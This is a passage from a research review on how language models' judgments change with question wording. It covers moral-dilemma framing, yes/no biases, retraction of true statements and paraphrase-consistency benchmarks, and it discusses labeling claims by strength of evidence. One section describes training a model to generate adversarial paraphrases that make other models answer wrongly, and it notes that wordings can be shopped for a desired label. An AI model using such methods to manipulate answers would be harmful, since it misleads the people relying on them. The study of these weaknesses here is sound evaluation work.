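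Human coding supports this reading. Two annotators classified 198 replies by the position each took. Of the 102 replies that the automatic scoring counted as endorsement, 39 did not endorse the act, and 25 of those opposed it. After Elkins and Chun adjusted for how they sampled the replies, genuine support across all the models was 34% for "should", 26% for "should not" and 42% for the longer negated proposal. The wording still mattered, but far less than under automatic scoring.

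A person could coherently disagree with both short proposals by holding that the act is permissible but not required. The annotators found this position in only one of 198 replies. The tendency to disagree with both therefore looks like an error, but a model that does have a view of the dilemma could make the same error if it is biased toward the word "disagree".

The written explanations offer limited evidence. The models had to state a decision and then explain it. In 32% of the coded replies from open models, the explanation contradicted the decision, compared with 4.5% for the US models and 3% for the Chinese ones. In those cases, the decision didn't report the view in the explanation. The model may have held that view all along and failed to use it, or formed it only while writing.

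The instability was at least as large when the experimenters removed the randomness from the models' output, so it did not come from chance variation between replies. Reasoning made some models more stable. In the larger audit, Grok 4.1's instability score fell from 0.48 to 0.23 with reasoning turned on, but other model families improved less, and on some dilemmas reasoning made the answers less stable.

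### True statements that models take back

Models' judgments of even simple facts can be unstable. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2026) asked 21 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither. They then asked again after putting 100 other statements before the question.

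Some prompts added statements from fiction that were probably in the training data, such as that Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean. Others added statements with names invented by a program, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Neither kind is evidence about Surat, so the answer should have stayed the same. Dies and colleagues counted a retraction whenever a model that had correctly called a statement true no longer did so.

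| Added statements | Cities, median retraction rate | Word definitions, median retraction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names, modeled on real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Invented names, modeled on fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Fiction, all statements | 27% | 34% |
| Fiction, only statements true within the story | 17% | 29% |

The typical model took back about half of its correct answers about cities after reading the invented names. The difference between invented and fictional names was less clear for statements about medical treatments. The pattern was similar with 20 or 50 added statements, and also when the results were compared with a prompt that began with true statements, so prompt length is unlikely to be the cause.

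Adding this text differs from rewording a question. A user would rarely put 100 nonsense statements before a question, and a model might reasonably treat the task as a game in which "neither" was a common answer. "True" was always option A, so the added text could have changed the models' preference for a letter. Still, a settled belief about where Surat is should survive most of this.

Dies and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from the rest using a model's internal activity. They then retrained it with the invented or fictional statements labeled as true. After retraining, fewer than 8% of the true statements in every subject lost their classification as true, and fewer than 2% of those about cities did.

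The probe was trained on activity recorded for each statement by itself, not after the model had read the 100 statements, and only the training labels changed. The result shows that a model's internal activity separates true statements from the invented ones well. It doesn't show whether that activity stays the same when strange text comes first, so it doesn't establish that the model holds a stable judgment despite its unstable answers.

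### Evidence for a stable judgment

The graded ratings Huang collected mostly agreed with free-text decisions, and Huang and colleagues could often recognize a model's pattern of moral judgments in another language. A model with no judgment at all should not produce such matches.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) extends this to beliefs about how likely events are. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance but turns down a bet on it at 2-to-1 odds, which is worth taking if the event's chance is above one in three. The two responses conflict, but they don't show that the model has no belief about the event. In the paper's tests, such conflicts were much rarer in the most capable models. A single underlying belief, converted to numbers differently in each format, could sometimes explain weaker models' responses. Such a model might rank ten claims in the same order every time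 and still call different ones "established", because its threshold for that label changes with the question.

A model that fails a logic test may also still have an assessment of the evidence. A doctor who knows a drug's trials well can judge the evidence correctly and still get a puzzle about two probable events wrong. Likewise, a model that never confuses "probably" with "certain" may know nothing about the drug.

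The timing of the answer may matter as much as the size of the model. The probability benchmark and the smaller audit both recorded a decision before the model had written any reasoning. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports that models' beliefs change meaningfully as they reason, so a model could start writing without a judgment and form one as it reasons. That would help a user who lets the model reason before answering. But if the model forms its judgment only after reading the question, the wording could still influence that judgment.

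### Claims the model knows little about

Neither side explains well how models judge obscure claims. The best evidence for stable judgments comes from moral dilemmas, which don't require a model to recall research. For a claim about an obscure soil fungus, a model may never have seen the few relevant papers. Consistent answers wouldn't settle the matter either, because a model could call every unfamiliar technical claim speculative however the question is worded. Its label would then reflect how unusual the claim sounds, not what the research found.

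If models have no settled judgment, it is hard to explain why the same models can be so consistent about other claims. The view is most plausible when limited to particular claims, since one model could have a settled judgment about smoking and lung cancer and none about the fungus. Testing it would require specifying in advance which claims a model has a settled judgment about.

Dies and colleagues grouped the true statements that models took back. Rare or obscure concepts, such as the word "ptomaine", were a recurring theme in 15 of the 21 models. Technical terms and borderline classifications, such as whether canola is an oil, each appeared in 12. Another language model proposed these themes, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. The main experiment varied how familiar the added statements were, so it didn't test whether models are less stable on unfamiliar claims.

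The available labels make the problem worse. "Speculative" means that researchers have little evidence, but a model's training data may include little evidence for a claim that a few specialists established decades ago. If the only choices are "established", "contested" and "speculative", no label indicates that the model lacks information about the research. "Speculative" is probably the closest fit, but a reader would take it as a description of the field.

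## Whether models favor yes or no

Some survey respondents tend to say "yes" whatever the question. If language models do the same, they will lean toward "established" when a user asks "Is it established?" and toward "speculative" when a user asks "Is it speculative?". A model that favors "no" will make the opposite errors. Researchers have reported both tendencies in tests of grammar, general knowledge, law and morality, but none of these tests required models to label claims as established or speculative.

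Asking the same question once with "agree" and once with "disagree" can separate some of a model's possible tendencies. Suppose a model has to say whether a contract clause is valid or void.

| Tendency | "Do you agree that the clause is valid?" | "Do you disagree that the clause is valid?" |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence, or a pull toward the word "yes" | More "yes" | More "yes" |
| Denying whatever the question proposes, or a pull toward the word "no" | More "no" | More "no" |
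| Favoring the verdict "valid" | More "yes" | More "no" |
| Favoring the verdict "void" | More "no" | More "yes" |

Comparing answers to the two wordings can't separate acquiescence from a bias toward the word "yes". Separating them requires a design like Huang's, which uses letters as answers. But a model that says "no" too often under both wordings is not acquiescing.

### Early tests on grammar and surveys

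*Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) was one of the first papers to report a lean toward "yes". The three models it tested also gave unstable answers and were close to chance on some language judgments. A model that can't tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one has little besides habit to base its answer on, so the lean may reflect how models answer hard questions more than how they answer questions in general.

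*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models for five biases known from surveys, including acquiescence, the tendency to agree. No model matched the human pattern on all five. Every model also changed its answers significantly after edits that don't produce these biases in people. Even Llama 2 70B, the most human-like of the nine, did so for three of the five biases.

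Their test of acquiescence was fairly small, with 176 questions, and ambiguously worded. They turned choices between two options into yes/no questions by adding phrases like "wouldn't you say" or "don't you agree", and answering "yes" to a negative question can mean either agreement or disagreement. The lack of a consistent pattern is therefore weak evidence that these models favored neither yes nor no.

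### General knowledge: the direction depends on the test

Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025), avoided this problem with plain questions, half of which had "yes" as the correct answer. One set tested knowledge of the world, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The other set gave a sentence of context, such as that Chao is making Yan's job easier, and asked whether Chao is helping Yan. They measured bias as

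bias = (number of "yes" answers − number of "no" answers) / number of questions

so a model that says "yes" to 70 of 100 questions has a bias of +0.40.

The tests covered 16 open models from four families: Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo. With no instructions or examples, all four families leaned toward "yes" on the first set, and all but Falcon leaned toward "no" on the second. Adding a short instruction and two worked examples, one with each answer, reduced the bias in three families. It also reversed some leans. For example, MPT went from a slight "yes" lean to a "no" lean on the first set.

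Bhatt and Ivanova found no consistent "yes" lean in models, and they suggest that the human bias toward "yes" is therefore mainly social. That bias could come from social pressure to agree, or from hearing "yes" more often than "no" while learning a language. Models learn from text without social pressure, so a consistent "yes" lean in them would have supported the second explanation. The inference is not very strong, because the text that models learn from is quite different from the conversations children hear.

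They also tried two ways to remove the bias. The first measures how much the model prefers "yes" to "no" when there is no question at all, then subtracts that preference. It often overcorrected. On the second set with worked examples, the average bias reversed direction and roughly doubled in size. The second method uses 80% of the questions to calculate

c = ½ × average of [log p(yes) − log p(no)]

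where p(yes) and p(no) are the model's probabilities for the two answers. It then shifts the two scores by c in opposite directions on the remaining 20%, which closes the average gap. This removed nearly all of the average bias in every condition and raised average accuracy by 1% to 7% in relative terms.

The second method works because Bhatt and Ivanova knew that half the answers should be "yes". Someone labeling claims from a literature review doesn't know what share is established. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are established, and an unbiased model usually says "no" to the others, so that log p(yes) − log p(no) averages −1.2. The correction would add 1.2 to the difference for every claim, as if the model were biased toward "no". Claims the model had given a 23% to 50% chance of being established would change from "no" to "yes", although the original answers were fine.

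### Moral dilemmas: a lean toward "no"

The best-known evidence that models lean toward "no" comes from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which compared models with people on moral dilemmas. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", while the 490 people in the study did not. The models also endorsed inaction more often than people did, which alone could produce many "no" answers, since "no" to "Should I do it?" means doing nothing. But the models' decisions also changed with the wording when the physical action stayed the same.

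According to the news site 404 Media, they suspect the cause is fine-tuning, the later training companies use to make a chatbot behave well. On Bhatt and Ivanova's questions, however, models trained to follow instructions were on average less biased than the same models without that training, in both question sets and with both kinds of prompt. Both could be right, because training a chatbot not to endorse harmful acts might make it say "no" to moral proposals without having the same effect on questions about iguanas. Neither study tested this directly.

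### Braun's five ways to ask a legal question

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) is the most direct test of acquiescence. It covers nine classification tasks with legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Some tasks need little legal knowledge, such as deciding whether a sentence contains a definition. Five models had to reply with one word: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o.

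Each of 7,595 items appeared in five phrasings:

- a neutral question that names two options, such as "valid" or "void"
- a plain yes/no question ("Is this clause valid?")
- "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?"
- "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

The first option in the neutral question, which Braun calls A, was always the one that the other four questions named. If models were prone to acquiescence, they should therefore have answered "yes" to the plain question more often than they chose A in the neutral one.

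In English, the opposite happened. Switching from two named options to yes/no increased answers for the second option, B, by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. "Do you agree" increased them by 29% to 187%, and "Don't you agree" by 21% to 148%. Braun reports more "no" answers to "Do you disagree" in four of the five models, even though "no" now meant A. He concludes that the models favor the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement.

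The table converts his English counts to percentages. The correct answer was A for about half of the items.

| Model | Chose A, neutral | "Yes", plain question | "Yes", "Do you agree" | "Yes", "Do you disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 92% |
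| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 57% |

These figures don't support a general pull toward "no". For "Do you disagree", Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose B in the neutral question. But "no" means A here, so the right comparison is with the number of A choices. Gemma chose A for 2,985 items and B for 409. If it had been perfectly consistent, it would have said "no" 2,985 times, an increase of 630% on Braun's measure. It said "no" 1,605 times, which he reports as an increase of 292%. All five models said "no" to this question less often than they chose A.

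The "agree" and "disagree" questions can also be compared directly, without the neutral question. A consistent model would say "yes" to one question in each pair, or half of them overall. GPT-4o said "yes" to 49%, but the other four models said "yes" to between 60% and 65%, which is what acquiescence or a pull toward "yes" would produce. The clearest case is Llama 3.3 70B on the definition task. It said "yes" to "agree" for 758 of 1,337 sentences and "yes" to "disagree" for 1,316, so it must have said "yes" to both for at least 737.

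B answers did rise after the switch to yes/no, but much of the rise occurred because the neutral question was a poor baseline. On the neutral question, three models chose A for at least 80% of the items, though A was correct for only half. One task produced at least 72% of the overall rise in B answers for every model. In this task, models decided whether a clause limits a party's liability, and the neutral version offered the choices "Cap" and "Uncapped". GPT-4o chose "Cap" for 1,226 of 1,246 clauses, though only 623 had one. When asked whether the clause specifies a cap, it said "yes" for only 214. Without this task, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o would have moved toward "yes".

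GPT-4o's 214 is also far too low, so it leaned toward "no" on that task. The instructions counted a time limit for bringing claims as a cap, which isn't what most people mean by "cap". The model may have followed the ordinary meaning, as smaller models did when an option's name conflicted with its definition.

In German and Polish, Braun found no clear pattern. The switch to yes/no changed the number of B answers by −24% to +220% in German and by −29% to +536% in Polish. The study can't show whether language is the reason, because each language had only one task and the share of correct "yes" answers differed greatly between the two. Only 37 of the 755 German clauses were void, while about two-thirds of the Polish clauses were abusive. When asked in German whether a clause was void, four of the five models said "yes" to between 159 and 372 clauses, far more than the 37 that were void.

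Braun acknowledges that legal texts may be unusual and that he tested only one prompt for each phrasing. A different neutral question about liability could have changed the main figures considerably. The statistical tests show that the phrasing changed the answers, but they don't show which phrasing was closer to the model's view.

### Three habits in newer models

Huang and colleagues took more recent measurements in their multilingual study of moral stories, dated October 2026. They also measured three habits of answering.

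The first is a preference for "yes" or "no". They asked about each act with opposite terms, such as "Was it wrong?" and "Was it right?", and took half the difference between the shares of replies on the same side of the moral question. The average was −0.11. This means that models judged an act wrong 22 percentage points less often when the question named "wrong" than when it named "right". Overall, they said "yes" about 39% of the time, compared with 50% for a consistent model. (Huang's b for the moral dilemmas is the full difference, so −0.11 here corresponds to −0.22 there.)

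They measured the other two habits by having models answer with letters that stood for complete statements, so no reply contained "yes" or "no". One habit is a preference for the statement listed second, which averaged +0.05. With that preference, a model that was otherwise evenly split would choose the second statement 55% of the time. The other is a preference for the statement containing the term named in the question, which averaged +0.08.

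| Model | "Yes" (+) or "no" (−) | Second-listed statement | Named term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.12 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.07 | +0.11 | +0.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.10 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.05 | +0.02 | +0.11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.14 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.19 | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | −0.12 | +0.12 | +0.20 |

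On plain questions, the models leaned toward "no" in all 48 combinations of model and language, a much more consistent result than any in the older studies. The size of this lean depended mainly on the particular combination, so a figure for a model in English may be wrong for the same model in Korean. The models used little or no reasoning in these tests.

Some of the −0.11 probably reflects correct answers, because "no" to both questions is correct for a neutral act such as wearing a blue shirt. Huang and colleagues found that the lean toward "no" was largest for acceptable acts, smaller for contested acts and smallest for clear violations, as we would expect if the measurement includes correct double "no" answers. Some of the lean may still be bias, but they didn't calculate how much.

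Mistral Medium 3.5 leans toward rejecting the term named in the question when it has to start with "yes" or "no", but strongly favors that term when it picks a lettered statement. Reversing the order of the options would remove the preference for the second option but not the preference for the named term.

When Huang and colleagues made the questions negative ("Wasn't it wrong?"), the preference for the second statement stayed about the same, and the preference for the named term almost disappeared. The measured yes/no preference reversed in 19 of the 48 combinations, probably because "yes" is ambiguous after a negative question.

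### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly about what counts as too many "yes" answers. Bhatt and Ivanova compare a model's answers with the correct ones, Braun compares them with the model's own choices on another prompt, and Huang and colleagues compare answers to opposite questions. The same replies in Braun's data lean toward "no" on his measure and toward "yes" when answers to opposite questions are compared.

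The first of these methods needs a known share of correct "yes" answers, and if the test is unbalanced, a biased model can score well, which hides the bias. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (2025) includes a translated set of medical research questions with the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe". Many models leaned toward "yes" or "maybe", which raised their scores because a disproportionate number of the correct answers were "yes". Newer models leaned less toward "yes" and scored lower as a result. This test is probably the most similar to asking about evidential status, since its questions are about what medical studies found. The models leaned in the opposite direction from the moral dilemmas, although translation errors make the result less reliable.

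The subject of a question can also affect the answer, because answering "yes" to a moral dilemma often means approving of an act, while answering "yes" to a question about iguanas only means accepting a fact. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models gave more negative judgments when they had two options than when they had a continuous scale, both for statements about values and for the sentiment of a text. This suggests that a choice between two verdicts can favor the negative one, whatever word is used for it.

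Some earlier results may come from how the researchers presented the options. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgments, and they argue that previous conclusions about those judgments don't hold up. Always listing "no" last could also have inflated some of the leans toward "no".

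The models also differ, and those from 2023 are several generations old. But even when every model gets the same questions and scoring, some favor yes and others favor no, as in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. It is therefore not safe to assume which answer a model favors if nobody has tested it on the kind of question at hand.

### What a "no" habit would do to evidential labels

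Suppose a model that favored neither answer would say "yes" to "Is it established that P?" 60% of the time and to "Is it speculative that P?" 20% of the time. If the −0.11 from the moral stories carried over unchanged, those figures would fall to 49% and 9%. The model would then understate the support for P when asked the first question, because it would say slightly more often than not that P isn't established. It would overstate the support when asked the second, because it would rarely warn that P is speculative.

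The effect on a whole review could be larger than it seems. Imagine 100 claims, of which 40 are established, 30 are contested and 30 are speculative. A model that knows this but turns one in five of its "yes" answers into "no" gives these results:

| What the user asks about each claim | "Yes" without the habit | "Yes" with the habit |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it established?" | 40 | 32 |
| "Is it speculative?" | 30 | 24 |

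A user who asks only the first question misses 8 established claims and may think the field is less mature than it is. Asking only the second gives no warning about 6 speculative claims, which is probably the more harmful error if someone plans to act on them. Asking both questions doesn't fix this, because a user who interprets two "no" answers as "contested" would count 44 contested claims instead of 30, wrongly including the 8 established and 6 speculative ones.

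A model that tends to answer "yes" would make the opposite errors, overstating a claim's support when asked "Is it established?" and understating it when asked "Is it speculative?" It would also answer "yes" to both questions for some claims, and that contradiction is easier to notice than a mistaken pair of "no" answers.

Changing the answer format could reverse the effect for the same model. If the user replaced "yes" and "no" with lettered statements, such as "The claim is established" and "The claim is speculative", the model would instead lean toward the term named in the question. Based on the averages from the moral stories, asking "Is it established?" would lower the share of "established" answers by 11 points in the yes/no format but raise it by 8 points in the lettered format, a 19-point difference for the same question and evidence.

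## What paraphrase benchmarks measure

Paraphrase benchmarks test a model with several ordinary wordings of the same question and measure how often its answer stays the same. Unlike a leading question, a good paraphrase doesn't push the model toward a particular answer. Almost all of these benchmarks use questions with known answers, such as trivia, school science or logic puzzles. None of those below had models label claims as established, contested or speculative.

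### From one question to a score

Researchers build a semantic-consistency benchmark by choosing a set of questions, rewording each one several ways, discarding any versions that change the meaning, and scoring how well a model's answers agree. For the claim about preference ratings and sycophancy, they might write ten versions of "Is this claim established, contested or speculative?"

One standard score, which *UniArk* (2024) defines formally, compares every pair of wordings. If there are *n* wordings and *n*ₖ of them receive label *k*, then

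consistency = Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose a model answers "established" to seven wordings and "speculative" to three. The ten answers form 45 pairs, of which 24 agree (21 among the seven and 3 among the three), so the score is 0.53. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) uses a simpler score, the share of wordings that receive the most common answer, which is 0.70 here.

| How ten answers split | Pairs that agree | Share with the most common answer |
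|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 4, 3 and 3 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

With ten wordings, the pairwise score can't fall below 0.44 if there are two labels, but it can fall to 0.27 if there are three, so scores from tests with different numbers of labels are not comparable. Neither score depends on which labels the model mixed up, so switching between "established" and "contested" lowers it as much as switching between "established" and "speculative".

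An average over many claims also doesn't show whether one wording is responsible for the disagreement. Suppose ten wordings are tested on 100 claims, and on each claim nine produce one label and the tenth produces the other. The average is 0.80 whether the odd wording varies from claim to claim or is always the same. If it varies, the errors are scattered and may partly cancel in a large review. If it is always the same, anyone who uses that wording gets a different label for all 100 claims.

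### The first benchmarks

The pairwise approach became common with ParaRel, which Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. The models of the time filled in blanks instead of holding conversations, so ParaRel tests them with 328 sentence templates covering 38 kinds of fact. Consistency was poor in every model they tested, but it varied a lot between kinds of fact.

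Writing equivalent templates is harder than it looks. To explain the method, *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) gives the example of "[X] was born in [Y]" and "[X] is originally from [Y]". An accurate model might complete these differently for someone who was born in Paris but grew up in Lyon.

Jang and colleagues' BECEL (2022) tests several kinds of consistency, including how negation affects answers, and no model did well on every test. For PopQA-TP (2023), Rabinovich and colleagues wrote paraphrases of factual questions by hand and found that consistency, combined with other signals, helps predict whether a model's answer is correct. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts and found that accuracy could change by up to 76 percentage points.

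Comparing free-text answers requires deciding whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, a step that one-word labels avoid. *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (2023) compared four automatic ways to make that decision.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

Paraphrasing questions, like reordering their answer options, can change many of a model's individual answers while leaving its overall accuracy nearly the same. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) measures how often answers change. The researchers had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, then gave every version to 34 models with the answer options in the same order.

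On average, the models gave more than one answer to paraphrases of the same question for between 15% and 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Accuracy usually fell too. On MMLU, the general-knowledge test, 28 models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original wording, five did about the same and one did better. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the original wording is enough to find out which model is best on average.

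The drop in accuracy may partly reflect memorization. If the original questions were in the training data, a model could recognize the exact wording and recall the answer. Lunardi and colleagues suggest this because the drop seemed more common on older benchmarks, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the task. In HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, a model reads the start of a passage and picks the best continuation, but Lunardi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment naturally. They argue that the paraphrases are sound because the number of different answers rose steadily as they added more wordings. This isn't good evidence, because adding a wording can never reduce that number, even if it changes the question entirely. They acknowledge that the paraphrases need manual checks.

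In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took more care to keep the meaning the same. They discarded near-copies, had a language model check that each paraphrase asks for exactly the same information, and then used a second model to check that the original and the paraphrase imply each other. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with the result 92% to 98% of the time. Thirteen models answered questions from two factual and two mathematical tests, with randomness turned off.

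The table compares each model's answers to the original wording with its most common result across all wordings. Answers on the factual tests, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, are graded correct, incorrect or not attempted. GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Model and test | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, most common result | Questions whose grade changed | Questions with two or more grades |
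|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1% | 0.6% | 21.8% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |

GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA changed by a tenth of a point, although the grade changed on about one question in seven. A changed grade doesn't always mean a model gained or lost a correct answer. Qwen3 1.7B was right about 1% of the time on SimpleQA, so nearly all its changes must have been between answering wrongly and not answering. The grades can also hide disagreement, since two different wrong answers both count as "incorrect".

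Faghih and colleagues report strict accuracy, which Kim and colleagues used for *Framing QA*, and also how often a model is right on at least one wording of a question. The second figure exceeded ordinary accuracy by as much as 30 percentage points, and they interpret the gap as knowledge that the model has but can't reliably retrieve. That interpretation is reasonable for a question like "In what year did this happen?", where a lucky guess is unlikely. It wouldn't work for evidential labels, because a model that picked at random among three labels would be right on at least one of ten wordings 98% of the time.

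Reasoning and larger size both made the Qwen3 models more consistent, but neither eliminated inconsistency. Lunardi and colleagues instead found that consistency fell by about 7% when they asked models to think step by step. They mostly used models from 2023 and 2024, several of which couldn't handle that instruction reliably.

Few paraphrase studies include the newest models, and some that include recent ones are very small. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but tests semantic consistency with only two pairs of prompts.

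### Searching for a wording that fails

Ordinary paraphrases show how a model behaves on average, which understates the effect of the worst wording. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find wordings that make other models answer incorrectly.

The starting questions were factual ones that the small model Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly. The paraphrasing model first learned to produce varied rewordings that a judge model, DeepSeek-V3, rated as equivalent. It then received a further reward when a rewording led Qwen2.5-3B to a wrong answer. The reward was zero if the judge rated the meaning as changed.

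Yu and colleagues then tested the paraphrases on other models, using only questions each model had answered correctly in the original wording.

| Model | SimpleQuestions, one paraphrase | SimpleQuestions, any of five | TruthfulQA, one paraphrase | TruthfulQA, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8% | 73.7% | 45.5% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.8% | 71.1% | 55.1% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 51.4% | 41.7% | 54.2% |
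| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 14.6% |

GPT-5 did far better than the others, but on SimpleQuestions about a quarter of its correct answers still became wrong under at least one of five paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 9.9% chance of causing an error, that share would be 41%. The errors must therefore be concentrated in particular questions, as they were in *Framing QA*.

Yu and colleagues left out every question that a model first got wrong, so these error rates count answers that paraphrasing spoiled but none that it corrected. The rates therefore don't measure the drop in accuracy. Faghih and colleagues found large swings in both directions, which suggests that paraphrasing would have corrected many answers.

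The paraphrasing model's special training may also matter less than it seems. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the paraphrases from the same instructions without that training, Qwen2.5-7B failed on at least one of five paraphrases for 84.5% of the TruthfulQA questions it had originally answered correctly, compared with 85.8% for the trained model's paraphrases. Both models were told to use confusing styles, such as double negatives and archaic language, which most users would never write.

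To check the judge, DeepSeek-V3, at least three graduate students compared each of 500 paraphrases with its original. By majority vote, they found that 83% of single paraphrases kept the meaning, while DeepSeek-V3 had approved 87% on the full set. If the sample is representative, at least one in twenty approved paraphrases had changed the question. The share could be higher among the paraphrases that caused errors, because the training rewarded any rewording that got past the judge and produced a wrong answer, and a subtle change of meaning does both. Such changes can't explain most of the smaller models' errors, but they could explain a good part of GPT-5's 6.2% on TruthfulQA.

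Whether the average or the worst case matters more depends on who writes the question. A researcher who asks once, in plain words, faces roughly the average risk. But someone who wants a claim labeled "established" can try wordings until one works and quote only that answer.

### When the scoring creates the disagreement

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers extract the answer. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates that differed in their instructions and answer formats. A common automatic scoring method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options and ignores what the model writes. Under this method, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model graded the written answers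 instead, the standard deviation was half a point.

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artifact of evaluation. That seems right for average accuracy, but their human evaluation suggests that individual answers are less stable. Annotators graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answers were correct under some templates and incorrect under others. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest benchmark, this happened for 48% of the questions.

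The same concern applies to part of *Hallucination-R1*, because Yu and colleagues graded one of their datasets, PopQA, by exact match. If a paraphrase led a model to give the right answer in different words, that answer may have counted as an error.

### How much disagreement to expect anyway

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model answers "established" 70% of the time and "speculative" 30% of the time, however the question is worded. Two of its answers will match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A benchmark would report a consistency of about 0.58, although wording has no effect on this model.

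Researchers can separate the effect of wording from chance by also repeating the identical question several times and comparing the variation. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) did this with models that score a robot's progress on a task from images. Across 300 cases, the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 when the researchers repeated the same prompt ten times and 0.52 when they paraphrased the instruction, so wording mattered much more than chance in that test.

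Many studies instead have the model always choose its most probable next word. This removes the random variation, but it can make small shifts look large and hide large ones. A rewording that lowers the probability of "established" from 51% to 49% flips the label, while one that lowers it from 95% to 55% leaves the label unchanged.

An experiment on a particular kind of framing needs a paraphrase baseline. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. It changed its answer on 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence, so the first figure alone isn't enough to show gender bias. They also reanalyzed an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical decisions, and only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect clearly larger than the baseline.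 Their method can detect real effects, since it did find gender bias in a task that involved guessing people's occupations from their biographies.

A flip rate doesn't record the direction of a change, so Yang and colleagues also estimate which way the answers move. Suppose that adding "Now that researchers have settled the matter" changes the evidential label for 15 of 100 claims, and a harmless paraphrase changes it for 14. Judging by those rates alone, the presupposition could have had no effect of its own. It probably did have one if all 15 changes were toward "established" and the other 14 had no consistent direction.

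### Consistent and wrong

A model that calls every claim "contested" gets a perfect consistency score because its answer never changes with the wording. It would apply that label both to the claim that smoking causes lung cancer and to the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism. Adding negated claims to the test wouldn't expose the problem, because if a claim is contested, so is its negation.

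Four of the models tested by Lunardi and colleagues (Falcon 7B, two versions of BLOOM and EuroLLM 1.7B) seem to have nearly always chosen the same option number. On each of the six benchmarks, all four have the same accuracy, between 22% and 27%, which would be very unlikely otherwise. Because the options stayed in the same order, a model that did this would have been perfectly consistent but no more accurate than chance.

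This could also explain a result that Lunardi and colleagues found puzzling. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51). Among larger models, more consistent ones tended to be more accurate (+0.79). Consistency is a useful sign of quality only for models that are reasonably good at the task.

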